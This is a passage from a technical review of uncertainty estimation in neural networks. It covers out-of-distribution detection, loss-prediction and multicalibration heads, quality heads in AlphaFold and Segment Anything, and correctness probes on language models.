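Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, object that a small upper constant itself causes collapse, citing a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small Lipschitz constant concentrate around their mean. But the theorem doesn't show that familiar and unfamiliar inputs become harder to separate, because dividing every representation by ten would shrink the constant and the spread equally without changing the Mahalanobis distance. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues train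 a set of reference vectors and describe each input by its similarity to them, as do Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*. Franchi and colleagues also point out that test accuracy can't reveal collapse, since two networks can be equally accurate on familiar data but discard different information.

### Limited gains and poor ranking of errors

Mukhoti and colleagues support the constraint with a comparison on ImageNet-O. DDU beat an ensemble when the backbone had residual connections and spectral normalisation, but with VGG-16, which has neither, DDU scored 0.517 against the ensemble's 0.566. However, the comparison changes the whole architecture, and they acknowledge that residual connections alone may explain part of the benefit.

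Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the constraints more directly, using another density-based head and another Gaussian-process head. The two-sided condition reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on tissue images from several hospitals. It also made the networks less accurate on shifted data. A network that has to keep a digit's colour in its representation can also rely on colour by mistake. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse.

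Postels and colleagues tested whether the scores rank wrong predictions above right ones as the data shift gradually. They used small photographs with added blur and noise (CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C), street scenes with similar corruptions (Cityscapes-C), and simulated drives into dusk and rain (CARLA-C). On the last two, the networks classify every pixel. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones.

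| Score | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU did worse than plain entropy everywhere, and worse than chance on CARLA-C. Its density doesn't depend on the prediction, so it can be low for a road at dusk, which is unfamiliar but still easy to recognise, and high for the blurred edge between two objects, which is familiar but hard to classify. SNGP, which uses the predicted probabilities, did much better. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms entropy, although it was marginally worse on CARLA-C. Stronger regularisation of the backbone did not reliably improve the ranking for either method.

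### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misconceived, so better regularisation would not resolve their objection.

1. Detection should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution.
2. A classifier trained only on familiar classes has no reason to learn features that separate them from unfamiliar inputs.
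3. Even if it happens to learn such features, nobody can tell which directions of φ(x) matter without knowing the unfamiliar inputs.
4. A confidence score measures doubt about which familiar label is right, and an input can be unfamiliar without causing such doubt.

They conclude that distances and confidence scores don't measure what detection requires, and that ensembles, larger models and cleverer formulas can't fix this.

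### Features the classifier never learned

To test whether the features are missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on representations from four ImageNet classifiers. The training images were labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, information a detector would never have in practice. On the difficult datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate new images of the two kinds. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on features.

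That claim is too strong, because the oracle is linear and most distance scores are not. If familiar representations form a ball and unfamiliar ones form a shell around it, no linear classifier can separate them, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly. The oracle's error also applies only to the layer it uses. According to *Catalyst* (2026), averaging a network's last feature map into φ(x) discards useful information, and statistics computed just before that step improve detection.

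A small network that Li and colleagues trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks illustrates the argument. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, dogs overlap almost entirely with cats. This is what one would expect from a network that only had to tell cats from vehicles, which it could do by detecting fur. But the low AUROC could also mean that the representation does separate dogs from cats in some minor direction, and that variation in other directions masks the difference when the distance is computed. An oracle trained on the dogs would show which explanation is right.

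*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives evidence that the information is often present. It measured how representations respond when parts of a network are switched off, in 19 settings with images, documents and text. A linear classifier trained with labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. Balachandran also warns that some failures come from the benchmark. One detector scored 0.326 on a class of documents that was supposed to be unfamiliar but was still in the training data. Removing the class and retraining raised the score to 0.911. The dogs were not in the training data, so this kind of mistake can't explain their low score.

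### Directions nobody can choose in advance

If the representation contains the information but detectors miss it, the argument depends mostly on its third step. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in familiar and unfamiliar representations together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. With the best of the four choices, AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this removed nearly all of the error that the oracle showed to be avoidable. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. The 32 directions that helped detect new object classes worsened the detection of textures and of plants and animals.

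Li and colleagues picked the number of directions by its test result, which slightly inflates the gain. It is also unclear how much of the gain required knowledge of the unfamiliar images, since dropping noisy, low-variance directions might help anyway. In another of their experiments, detection of new object classes improved steadily as they gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. This suggests that some of the gain may not require unfamiliar data, because replacing Σ doesn't use any. They still needed such data to find out that the change helps.

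Janiak and colleagues claim to make a choice of this kind from familiar data alone. They replace φ(x) by φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖^β, which changes its length but not its direction, and pick β from how tightly the familiar classes cluster and how many directions they locally occupy. They report that this usually beats fixed values of β. However, the rule still depends partly on unfamiliar data, because they found it by looking for properties associated with good detection on known benchmarks. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that there is no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one unfamiliar distribution works on another.

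The paper supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. A detector built from familiar data relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ, and no assumption holds for all of them. The assumption behind DDU works very well for detecting house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles, but the Mahalanobis distance is nearly useless for detecting dogs among cats.

### Confidence, epistemic uncertainty and density

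Confidence scores often fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier appropriately assigns low confidence to any single label. Li and colleagues found that confidence separated these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got such high confidence that detection was close to chance. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the highest class probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

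They extend the objection to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, a model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. This is a good argument against a last layer whose features all vary in training, but it doesn't cover every model. If all the weights in the previous section's tiny network are uncertain, more data of the same kind would never bring the variance for the image with x = (1, 5) below 25.

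An exact density would not be enough either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by their true familiar density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them by x itself gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to lie to the right. Someone who knew this could detect them better with a wrong model of the familiar data, centred far to the left, than with the true density.

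### Training on example outliers

The obvious reply is to show the network some unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the classification loss ℓ:

L = E_familiar[ℓ(f(φ(x)), y)] + α · E_outlier[ℓ(f(φ(x′)), u)],

where u gives every class the same probability. The network learns to be confident on its training classes and undecided on the outliers. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in this way, with photographs of other objects as outliers, detection improved on most unfamiliar datasets. It did not improve on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

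Training on the outliers reduced accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes by more than 10%. Because the outliers were so varied, the network apparently learned to make uncertain predictions for anything slightly unusual. Li and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because most users would rather have a correct answer on a blurred photograph than a warning.

Another version adds an extra class for "anything else". One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* cites work showing that the advantage of outlier exposure also fades as benchmarks grow.

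The outlier term reduces accuracy because it changes the backbone and the task head. Training a separate head on a frozen backbone avoids this loss, since the task head's predictions stay the same. The oracle in Li and colleagues' first experiment is such a head, so its advantage over the Mahalanobis distance shows how much well-chosen outliers can help. A hospital that knows it will receive images from a particular new scanner can collect some and use them to train a head of this kind. This doesn't help with shifts that nobody has foreseen, where Li and colleagues' answer is strongest.

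### Richer pretrained features

If a classifier lacks features because its task didn't require them, a backbone trained on more varied data should have more of them. Li and colleagues accept that this helps. When the highest class probability was used to detect new object classes, the FPR@95 was 77% with a ResNet-50 and 56% with DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels. Charpentier and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet raised the detection scores of their two heads, from 80 to 90 out of 100 for the Gaussian-process head and from 86 to 89 for the density-based head.

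Li and colleagues argue that progress is slow and incomplete. Even with their largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse. They add that some gains are illusory, because detection improves sharply when the pretraining data contain classes that the benchmark counts as unfamiliar.

Newer models have not overturned this. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a small fish called a Denison barb, labelled as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector can't exploit differences between sources. The paper tests eight classifiers with 21 detectors. The best combination, a frozen DINOv3 model with a form of the relative Mahalanobis distance,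 had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, while the best for a ResNet-50 was 80.2%. These images are about as hard as unfamiliar images get, because people had already mistaken them for familiar classes. An odd scanner may be much easier to detect, but a warning would be most useful on images like these.

### Flagging errors instead of new inputs

A different reply is that a detector should flag inputs that the network gets wrong, rather than unfamiliar ones. Postels and colleagues evaluated the scores by this standard. Ben's X-ray is unfamiliar, but the network reads it correctly, so a warning only wastes the radiologist's time. Both goals require flagging an input from a new class, because every answer available to the network is wrong. The goals can differ under covariate shift, because the network may still be correct on a shifted input.

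Li and colleagues largely agree. They write that developers should decide whether a network should recognise shifted inputs or cope with them, and they give images from different hospitals as a case for coping. They add that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to some changes, such as an object being moved or rotated. The less sensitive a network is to a change, the less its predictions can reveal that the change occurred.

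The existing scores still perform poorly when the goal changes, though. *MOOD* (2026) tested them in 264 settings in which networks predict properties of materials. Every detector that used no labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and probes trained with labels reached only 0.554. When the detectors were used to decide whether the network should abstain, they closed at most 37% of the gap between random and ideal abstention. A head needs examples of the network's mistakes to detect an error like Carla's.

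## Heads that predict error or output quality

Developers can easily collect examples of a network's mistakes by running it on labelled data and recording the loss for each prediction. An auxiliary head can then learn to predict that loss from φ(x) and estimate it for unlabelled inputs. The variance head described earlier is a simple case, because its best output is the expected squared error.

### The loss-prediction module

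In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) added a loss-predicting head to networks that classify images, detect objects and locate body joints. They wanted to use it for active learning, where the network's scores determine which images people should label next. They trained the network and the head on 1,000 labelled images, added the 1,000 images with the highest predicted losses to the training set, and repeated the process. For CIFAR-10, they chose each batch from 10,000 randomly selected unlabelled images, because the top images from a larger pool tend to be near-duplicates.

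The head takes feature maps from several depths of the backbone, averages each over the image, and combines the averages into one number. Its labels are the task losses on the training images, which the training algorithm computes anyway.

Training the head with squared error failed. The losses shrink as the network learns, so the head mostly followed their overall scale. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained it on pairs of images. If image i has a higher loss than image j, and the head predicts l̂_i and l̂_j, the penalty is

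max(0, 1 − (l̂_i − l̂_j)).

Predictions of 2.5 and 1.0 give no penalty, while 1.2 and 1.0 give a penalty of 0.8. Adding a constant to every prediction does not change the penalty, so the output ranks images but does not estimate the size of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Yoo and Kweon let the head's gradient also update the backbone for the first 120 of 200 epochs, then stopped it.

The table shows how often the head ranked two test images correctly, and how well the networks performed after the last cycle for each image selection method. Core-set selection picks images that together represent the whole pool.

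| Task and measure | Pairs ranked correctly | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Loss head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 91% | 87.64 | 90.59 | 90.10 | 91.01 |
| Object detection, mean average precision (%) | about 70% | 71.17 | 72.22 | 71.71 | 73.38 |
| Body joints, share located (%) | about 75% | 78.62 | 78.99 | 79.85 | 80.46 |

The head beat entropy by only 0.42 points in classification, where the task head already outputs probabilities. It beat entropy by more on the other tasks, although it ranked pairs less accurately there. The joint-locating network outputs heat maps trained with squared error, so Yoo and Kweon had to convert them into probabilities to compute entropy. On that task, the correlation with actual loss was 0.68 for predicted loss and 0.45 for entropy.

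An image with a high loss isn't always worth labelling. Ana's X-ray has a high expected loss because radiologists disagree about shadows like hers, and labelling more images like it would not reduce that loss.

### Excess risk and DEUP

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, subtract the part of the loss that no amount of training could remove. Let R(x) be the network's expected loss at x, and A(x) the expected loss of the best possible prediction. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the excess risk,

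ER(x) = R(x) − A(x).

For squared error, A(x) is the noise variance, and the excess risk is the squared difference between the predicted and true means. For the patients who stay eight days on average while the network predicts five, the excess risk is (8 − 5)² = 9. Excess risk therefore includes the shared bias that disagreement between heads does not measure.

DEUP stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. It trains a head e(x) to predict the network's loss on held-out data, using ordinary regression, and then outputs

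u(x) = e(x) − a(x),

where a(x) is an estimate of A(x). Single outcomes are enough to learn e(x), but usually not a(x). Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero if the outcomes contain no noise. If they can observe several outcomes for the same input, as biologists do when they repeat an assay, they estimate the noise from the variance of those outcomes. Otherwise they again set a(x) to zero and treat the predicted loss as a pessimistic estimate. That gives a correct ranking only if the noise is about the same for every input, which isn't true of X-rays.

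### Errors on data the network has not trained on

Like a variance head, a loss head trained on an overfitted network's training errors gives estimates that are too low. Lahlou and colleagues therefore use held-out errors. Yoo and Kweon use training images, but their pairwise penalty ignores the overall size of the losses, which reduces the harm. Even so, the order of the tiny losses on memorised images may be mostly noise.

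When data are scarce, holding out labeled examples leaves fewer for training the network. One remedy is to split the data into K parts, train the network on K − 1 of them, record its errors on the remaining part, and repeat with new splits. This requires training the network several times, which removes part of the computational advantage of using heads.

Active learning supplies held-out errors without a separate held-out set, because each new example can be used to test the network before the network trains on it. But the recorded error soon becomes outdated, since the network's error on an example usually falls after training on it. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error head not only the input x but also features that depend on the current training set, such as the density of training data near x and the variance of a Gaussian process or an ensemble at x. They found in their tests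 that x alone was not enough.

With these inputs, DEUP works partly by correcting other uncertainty scores. In one illustration, a Gaussian process has training points on both sides of a gap, and its variance inside the gap is far too small. The error head learns what errors occur when the variance is small, and gives more reasonable uncertainty estimates in the gap.

Lahlou and colleagues argue that information about the training set also answers Bengs and colleagues' objection to learning epistemic uncertainty from a loss. This information helps estimate e(x), whose target is an observed error rather than an unobservable distribution. Estimating a(x) still requires repeated outcomes or outside knowledge of the noise.

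### Independent tests

DEUP performed poorly in a recent test. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise. This made it possible to calculate the correct uncertainty for each input and compare the estimates of 17 methods with it.

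Their measure of epistemic uncertainty fixes a weakness of excess risk. A network that has no data about some kind of patient may guess the right average by luck, which makes its excess risk zero although nobody could have known. Wizgall and colleagues average the excess risk over all functions that remain plausible given the training data. For squared error, the result is

variance of the plausible means + (their average − prediction)².

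If average stays of 4, 8 and 12 days are equally plausible, the variance is 10.7. A prediction of 8 has an uncertainty of 10.7 even if 8 is correct, and a prediction of 5 has an uncertainty of 19.7.

The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, with DEUP and an evidential network doing worst. Estimates from all 17 methods tracked the variance term more closely than the whole measure, so even DEUP, which should capture the bias term, failed to do so. In a second test, the methods had to separate red wines from white ones after training on white wines alone, so a head that learns from errors had no examples of errors on red wines. DEUP had an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.968 for an ensemble and 0.982 for the Mahalanobis distance.

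Wizgall and colleagues gave DEUP one constant noise level, so its ranking mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty wherever the noise varies. They also tested small networks on numerical tabular data, so the results may not carry over to heads on large pretrained backbones. But the results are good evidence that an error head does not detect unfamiliar inputs by default.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods for image classifiers, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The methods included a loss head and a head that predicts the probability that the predicted class is correct. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary classifier at separating wrong answers from right ones. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but their lead disappeared when the methods were compared at similar classification accuracy.

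When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with increasing noise, blur and similar changes, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that the variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference. The methods' rankings also differed greatly between the two datasets on nine of the 13 tasks, so a head that works on CIFAR-10 needs to be retested before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

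### The self-estimate

Why does a loss head add so little to a good classifier? Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, point out that a classifier's probability already implies an estimate of its loss. If a network gives pneumonia a probability p and p is correct, the squared loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise. Its average is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

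This is the network's self-estimate, H(p). For log loss, it is the entropy of the prediction. The same construction works for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose average is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

A loss head is useful only if it predicts the loss better than H(p) does. Gollakota and colleagues define its advantage as the squared error of the self-estimate minus the squared error of the head, averaged over inputs. They sort loss heads by the information available to them:

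- A prediction-only head takes p and nothing else. The self-estimate belongs here.
- An input-aware head also takes the input itself.
- A representation-aware head takes a representation as well. It can be internal, like φ(x), or external, such as the features of another model or a doctor's notes.

An internal representation contains only information that was already in the input, but it helps a small head that could not compute the same features from pixels. An external representation can add information that the input lacks.

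### A head that finds the error has found the correction

Suppose a network gives every patient a 0.7 probability of pneumonia. The patients belong to two equally large groups, with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The self-estimate of the squared loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everyone. The true expected losses are

0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13 in the first group, and

0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29 in the second.

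Their average is 0.21, so the self-estimate is right overall but wrong in both groups. A head that can distinguish the groups can learn to output 0.13 for one and 0.29 for the other.

These two numbers are enough to correct the network. For any label y,

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

If the true rate in a group is q, averaging over the group gives a loss that differs from the self-estimate by (q − p)(1 − 2p). Solving for q gives

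q = p + (loss − p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p).

This is 0.7 + (−0.08)/(−0.4) = 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 + 0.08/(−0.4) = 0.5 for the second. Replacing 0.7 with these probabilities lowers the average squared loss from 0.21 to 0.17.

The network in this example is calibrated, since 70% of its patients have pneumonia, but it is not calibrated within the groups. Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup that a given class C of functions can pick out. Gollakota and colleagues measure the failure by

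MCE = max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) · c(x)]|,

where each c takes values between −1 and 1, and may depend on anything the head has access to. A function that equals 1 in the first group and −1 in the second reveals an error of 0.2.

### The equivalence theorem

The main theorem links this error to loss prediction. Let F be a class of possible loss heads f, and let H′(p) be the slope of H, which is 1 − 2p for squared loss. Each head f defines a function c = (f − H(p)) · H′(p), and C contains all of these. Then

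½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE ≤ √(largest advantage in F′),

where F′ contains the heads in F and mixtures of them with the self-estimate. By the left inequality, any head with an advantage exposes a multicalibration failure. By the right one, any failure that C can detect provides a loss head with an advantage.

The proof uses the identity above, which for every proper loss takes the form loss − H(p) = (y − p)H′(p). The self-estimate's error is therefore the network's calibration error times a known factor. Replacing H(p) with f can lower the squared error only if the change f − H(p) is correlated with (y − p)H′(p), and that correlation is one of the quantities in the multicalibration error. Conversely, if the correlation is β, adding β times the change to the self-estimate lowers its squared error by at least β².

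In the pneumonia example, the best head changes the self-estimate by 0.08 in each direction, so its advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064, which is small given that the network's probabilities are off by 20 percentage points. Individual losses are either 0.09 or 0.49, so they vary far more within each group than between the groups. Even the best head lowers the self-estimate's squared error only from 0.0336 to 0.0272. A small advantage can therefore indicate a large calibration failure, and finding it may take a lot of data.

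In this example, the excess risk is 0.04 in both groups, because noise accounts for 0.09 of the predicted loss of 0.13 in the first group and 0.25 of the 0.29 in the second. When DEUP sets a(x) to zero, it leaves this noise in its estimates, and the second group wrongly looks much more uncertain.

### Blind spots

If p is 0.5, then 1 − 2p is zero, and the squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 for everyone, while half the patients have a true rate of 0.9 and half have a true rate of 0.1. The network's estimate of its own loss is exactly right, so no loss head can improve on it, even though the network is useless for telling the two groups apart. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest using several losses with blind spots at different values of p.

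Confident errors are much easier to find. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.96 to every image with the misleading pattern in Carla's X-ray, but only 60% of these images show pneumonia. The self-estimate is 0.04, but the true expected loss is 0.37. A head could learn this large difference if φ(x) contains the pattern and the held-out data include enough healthy patients like Carla. Her own hospital's data may include too few, because the pattern nearly always accompanied pneumonia there.

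### The dilemma for two-headed networks

The theorem creates a dilemma for anyone who trains a task head and a loss head on one classifier. If the loss head predicts the loss no better than the self-estimate when training ends, the self-estimate would have been enough without a second head. If the loss head is more accurate, the task head's probabilities could be improved, and the loss head can be used to find where to change them. Gollakota and colleagues add that the loss head may still help during training by identifying regions where the predictions fail.

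They tested the theory on two tables of bank data, using four kinds of input-aware loss head and checking calibration in 13 and 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. The loss heads' advantage grew with the calibration error of the worst subgroup. Logistic regressions, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated, so the loss heads had almost nothing to improve.

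Image classifiers can leave more room for a loss head to help. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on 80% of each training set and fitted a small loss head to φ(x) on the rest. During training, the head's advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but rose considerably on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. It still rose when they first corrected the network's general overconfidence by rescaling its outputs, so the increase didn't come only from general overconfidence. With deep ensembles, the advantage increased little on any of the three datasets. These results measure change since the first pass through the data, so they don't show how large the final advantage was.

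A classifier can be far from optimal at rejecting its own errors even when a loss head can't beat its self-estimate, though Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such a classifier is effectively optimal. If φ(x) merges the two groups of patients in the example above, no head on φ(x) can beat the self-estimate, and the network's accuracy is 70%. Rejecting the second group would raise it to 90%.

The second half of the dilemma is also less severe with many classes. With two classes, the predicted loss determines the corrected probability, but with a hundred, a head may predict that the top answer is wrong 40% of the time without identifying which of the other 99 is right. The developer can then lower the stated confidence, but needs more information to choose a better answer.

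### Extra information

A loss head can have an advantage if it uses information that the network never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere and also has its patients' medical histories. If two groups of patients differ only in whether they have a fever, which doesn't show on the X-ray, the classifier may be as good as any function of the image can be. A head that also takes the patient's record can still predict the classifier's losses better than the image alone allows. External features can also come from a larger pretrained model. They cite work that used the image features of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to find where other classifiers fail.

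The dilemma partly remains, because the hospital could use the same records to correct the probabilities. But that may require permission to change a medical product, whereas a separate warning doesn't change the product's predictions.

Labels from the new hospital are another kind of extra information. The theorem compares the head with the network's self-estimate on one distribution, so even if the network is multicalibrated at the first hospital, a head could predict its errors much better than the self-estimate does at the second. A head trained on errors from the first hospital won't necessarily do so.

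### Masks, protein structures and translations

The theory assumes that the network outputs a probability. Gollakota and colleagues accept that a second head can be useful for the many networks that output something else, because these may not provide an estimate of their own error for the head to improve on. Yoo and Kweon's larger gain over entropy for body joints fits this explanation.

Gollakota and colleagues give the example of Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023 to outline objects in images. Since a click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, the model proposes several outlines, called masks. A small head predicts the quality of each mask, measured by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the area they cover together. Two masks of 100 pixels that share 80 have a score of 80/120, or about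 0.67. The labels need no extra annotation, because the true mask is known during training and the score can be computed from it and the predicted mask. Gollakota and colleagues note that this head also played a key part in collecting further training data.

A segmentation network's per-pixel probabilities don't determine the expected score of the mask, because that score also depends on how errors are correlated across pixels. Errors in neighbouring pixels tend to occur together, and the quality head can learn how this affects the score from whole masks.

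AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, has two heads that predict different kinds of error. One head predicts a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for each residue, which is one of the building blocks in a protein's chain. The true score is the share of distances to nearby residues that the predicted structure gets right, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the four shares are 40%, 60%, 90% and 100%, the score is 72.5. The labels come from comparing predicted structures with experimentally determined ones.

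For each pair of residues i and j, the other head predicts how far residue j would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at residue i. This pairwise error can be high even when pLDDT is correctly high. Suppose a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, and AlphaFold predicts each part correctly but places them at the wrong angle. pLDDT can be correctly high almost everywhere, because most residues have only neighbours from their own part. The pairwise error between the parts should be high, so someone who looks only at pLDDT would miss that the overall shape is wrong.

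In machine translation, this task is called quality estimation. A network takes the original sentence and its translation, without a reference translation, and predicts the rating a human would give or the amount of editing the translation needs. People have to supply these labels, so they cost far more than labels a program can compute by comparing masks or distances. The translation model's own probabilities are a poor measure of quality, because if a sentence has ten equally good translations, each may get only a tenth of the probability. The quality head can also fail confidently. If it has mostly learned to recognise fluent text, it will give a high rating to a translation that changes a dose of 5 mg to 50 mg but is otherwise perfect.

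Developers often use such heads to choose the best of several outputs, but choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates. If three masks all have a true score of 0.80, and the head's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the three predictions is about 0.84 on average. The overestimate grows with more candidates, so a quality head that is accurate for single outputs can still be overconfident about the output it selects. Reward models have the same problem.

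## Correctness heads on language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. As in translation, the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, so the probability of a text is not the probability that it is right. A correctness head, usually trained on graded answers, uses the model's activations to estimate whether an answer is right.

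### Making the training data

Training works as it does for a loss head, except that the target is a grade for each response to a question with a known answer. Developers can collect one response per question by always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding), or sample several at random. Comparing strings is enough to grade a short answer such as "Canberra", but longer responses need a method that tolerates different wording. ROUGE-L measures how much a response's word sequence overlaps with that of the reference answer. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade the response.

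The choice of activations is less obvious than for an image classifier, because a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. Developers commonly use the vector at the last token of the question, the vector at the last token of the response, or the average over all response tokens. Each token's vector can contain information about all earlier tokens, so a single one may be enough.

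### Predicting success before the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a head to estimate the probability that a model would answer a question correctly, before the model began its answer. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled 1 and 10 labelled 0, so the head minimises its cross-entropy loss on that question by outputting 20/30.

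Training changed the whole model along with the head, so the results don't show what a frozen representation contains. On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) separated questions it mostly answered correctly from the others with an AUROC of 0.864, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

A high P(IK) doesn't require knowledge in any strong sense. If the question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that guesses at random is right about three times in four, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge.

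### Judging statements and claims

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, predicts whether a given statement is true. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Azaria and Mitchell collected training data by feeding a language model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and recording the activations at an internal layer. The head is a small network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers between the 16th and the 32nd of two 32-layer models. They trained the head on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Later researchers have applied the same network to answers that the model wrote itself, and the SAPLMA results below are for such answers.

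*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) presents uncertainty heads that score individual claims, because a long answer can contain both true and false ones. Each head is a small transformer that takes token probabilities and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Shelmanov and colleagues report that the heads remain accurate on new kinds of prompt and in languages that their training didn't include. They released heads for models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 families.

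### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid the need for reference answers by predicting how much a model's answers would differ in meaning. For each training question they drew ten answers and used a second model to group answers that imply each other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

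If seven answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, H is 0.61. If all ten mean the same city, H is 0. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the activations of one response whether H is above a threshold, so using it doesn't require sampling ten answers. Low entropy doesn't guarantee correctness, because all ten answers could wrongly be Sydney.

Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which are the same logistic regression trained on correctness labels. The two performed similarly on tasks they had been trained on. On new question-answering datasets, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to recover because it is a property of the model, while accuracy probes may learn features specific to a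 dataset, such as which subjects the model is good at.

A newer comparison by Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, contradicts this ranking. With Qwen3.5-9B on three unseen datasets, the semantic entropy probe had AUROCs of 0.818, 0.639 and 0.769, while SAPLMA, which is trained on correctness, had 0.889, 0.785 and 0.843. SAPLMA is also a larger network than the probe's logistic regression, so the difference may not come from the training target.

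### Scores for questions and scores for answers

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about one answer to it. P(IK) and semantic entropy apply to the question, while SAPLMA and the uncertainty heads score a particular text.

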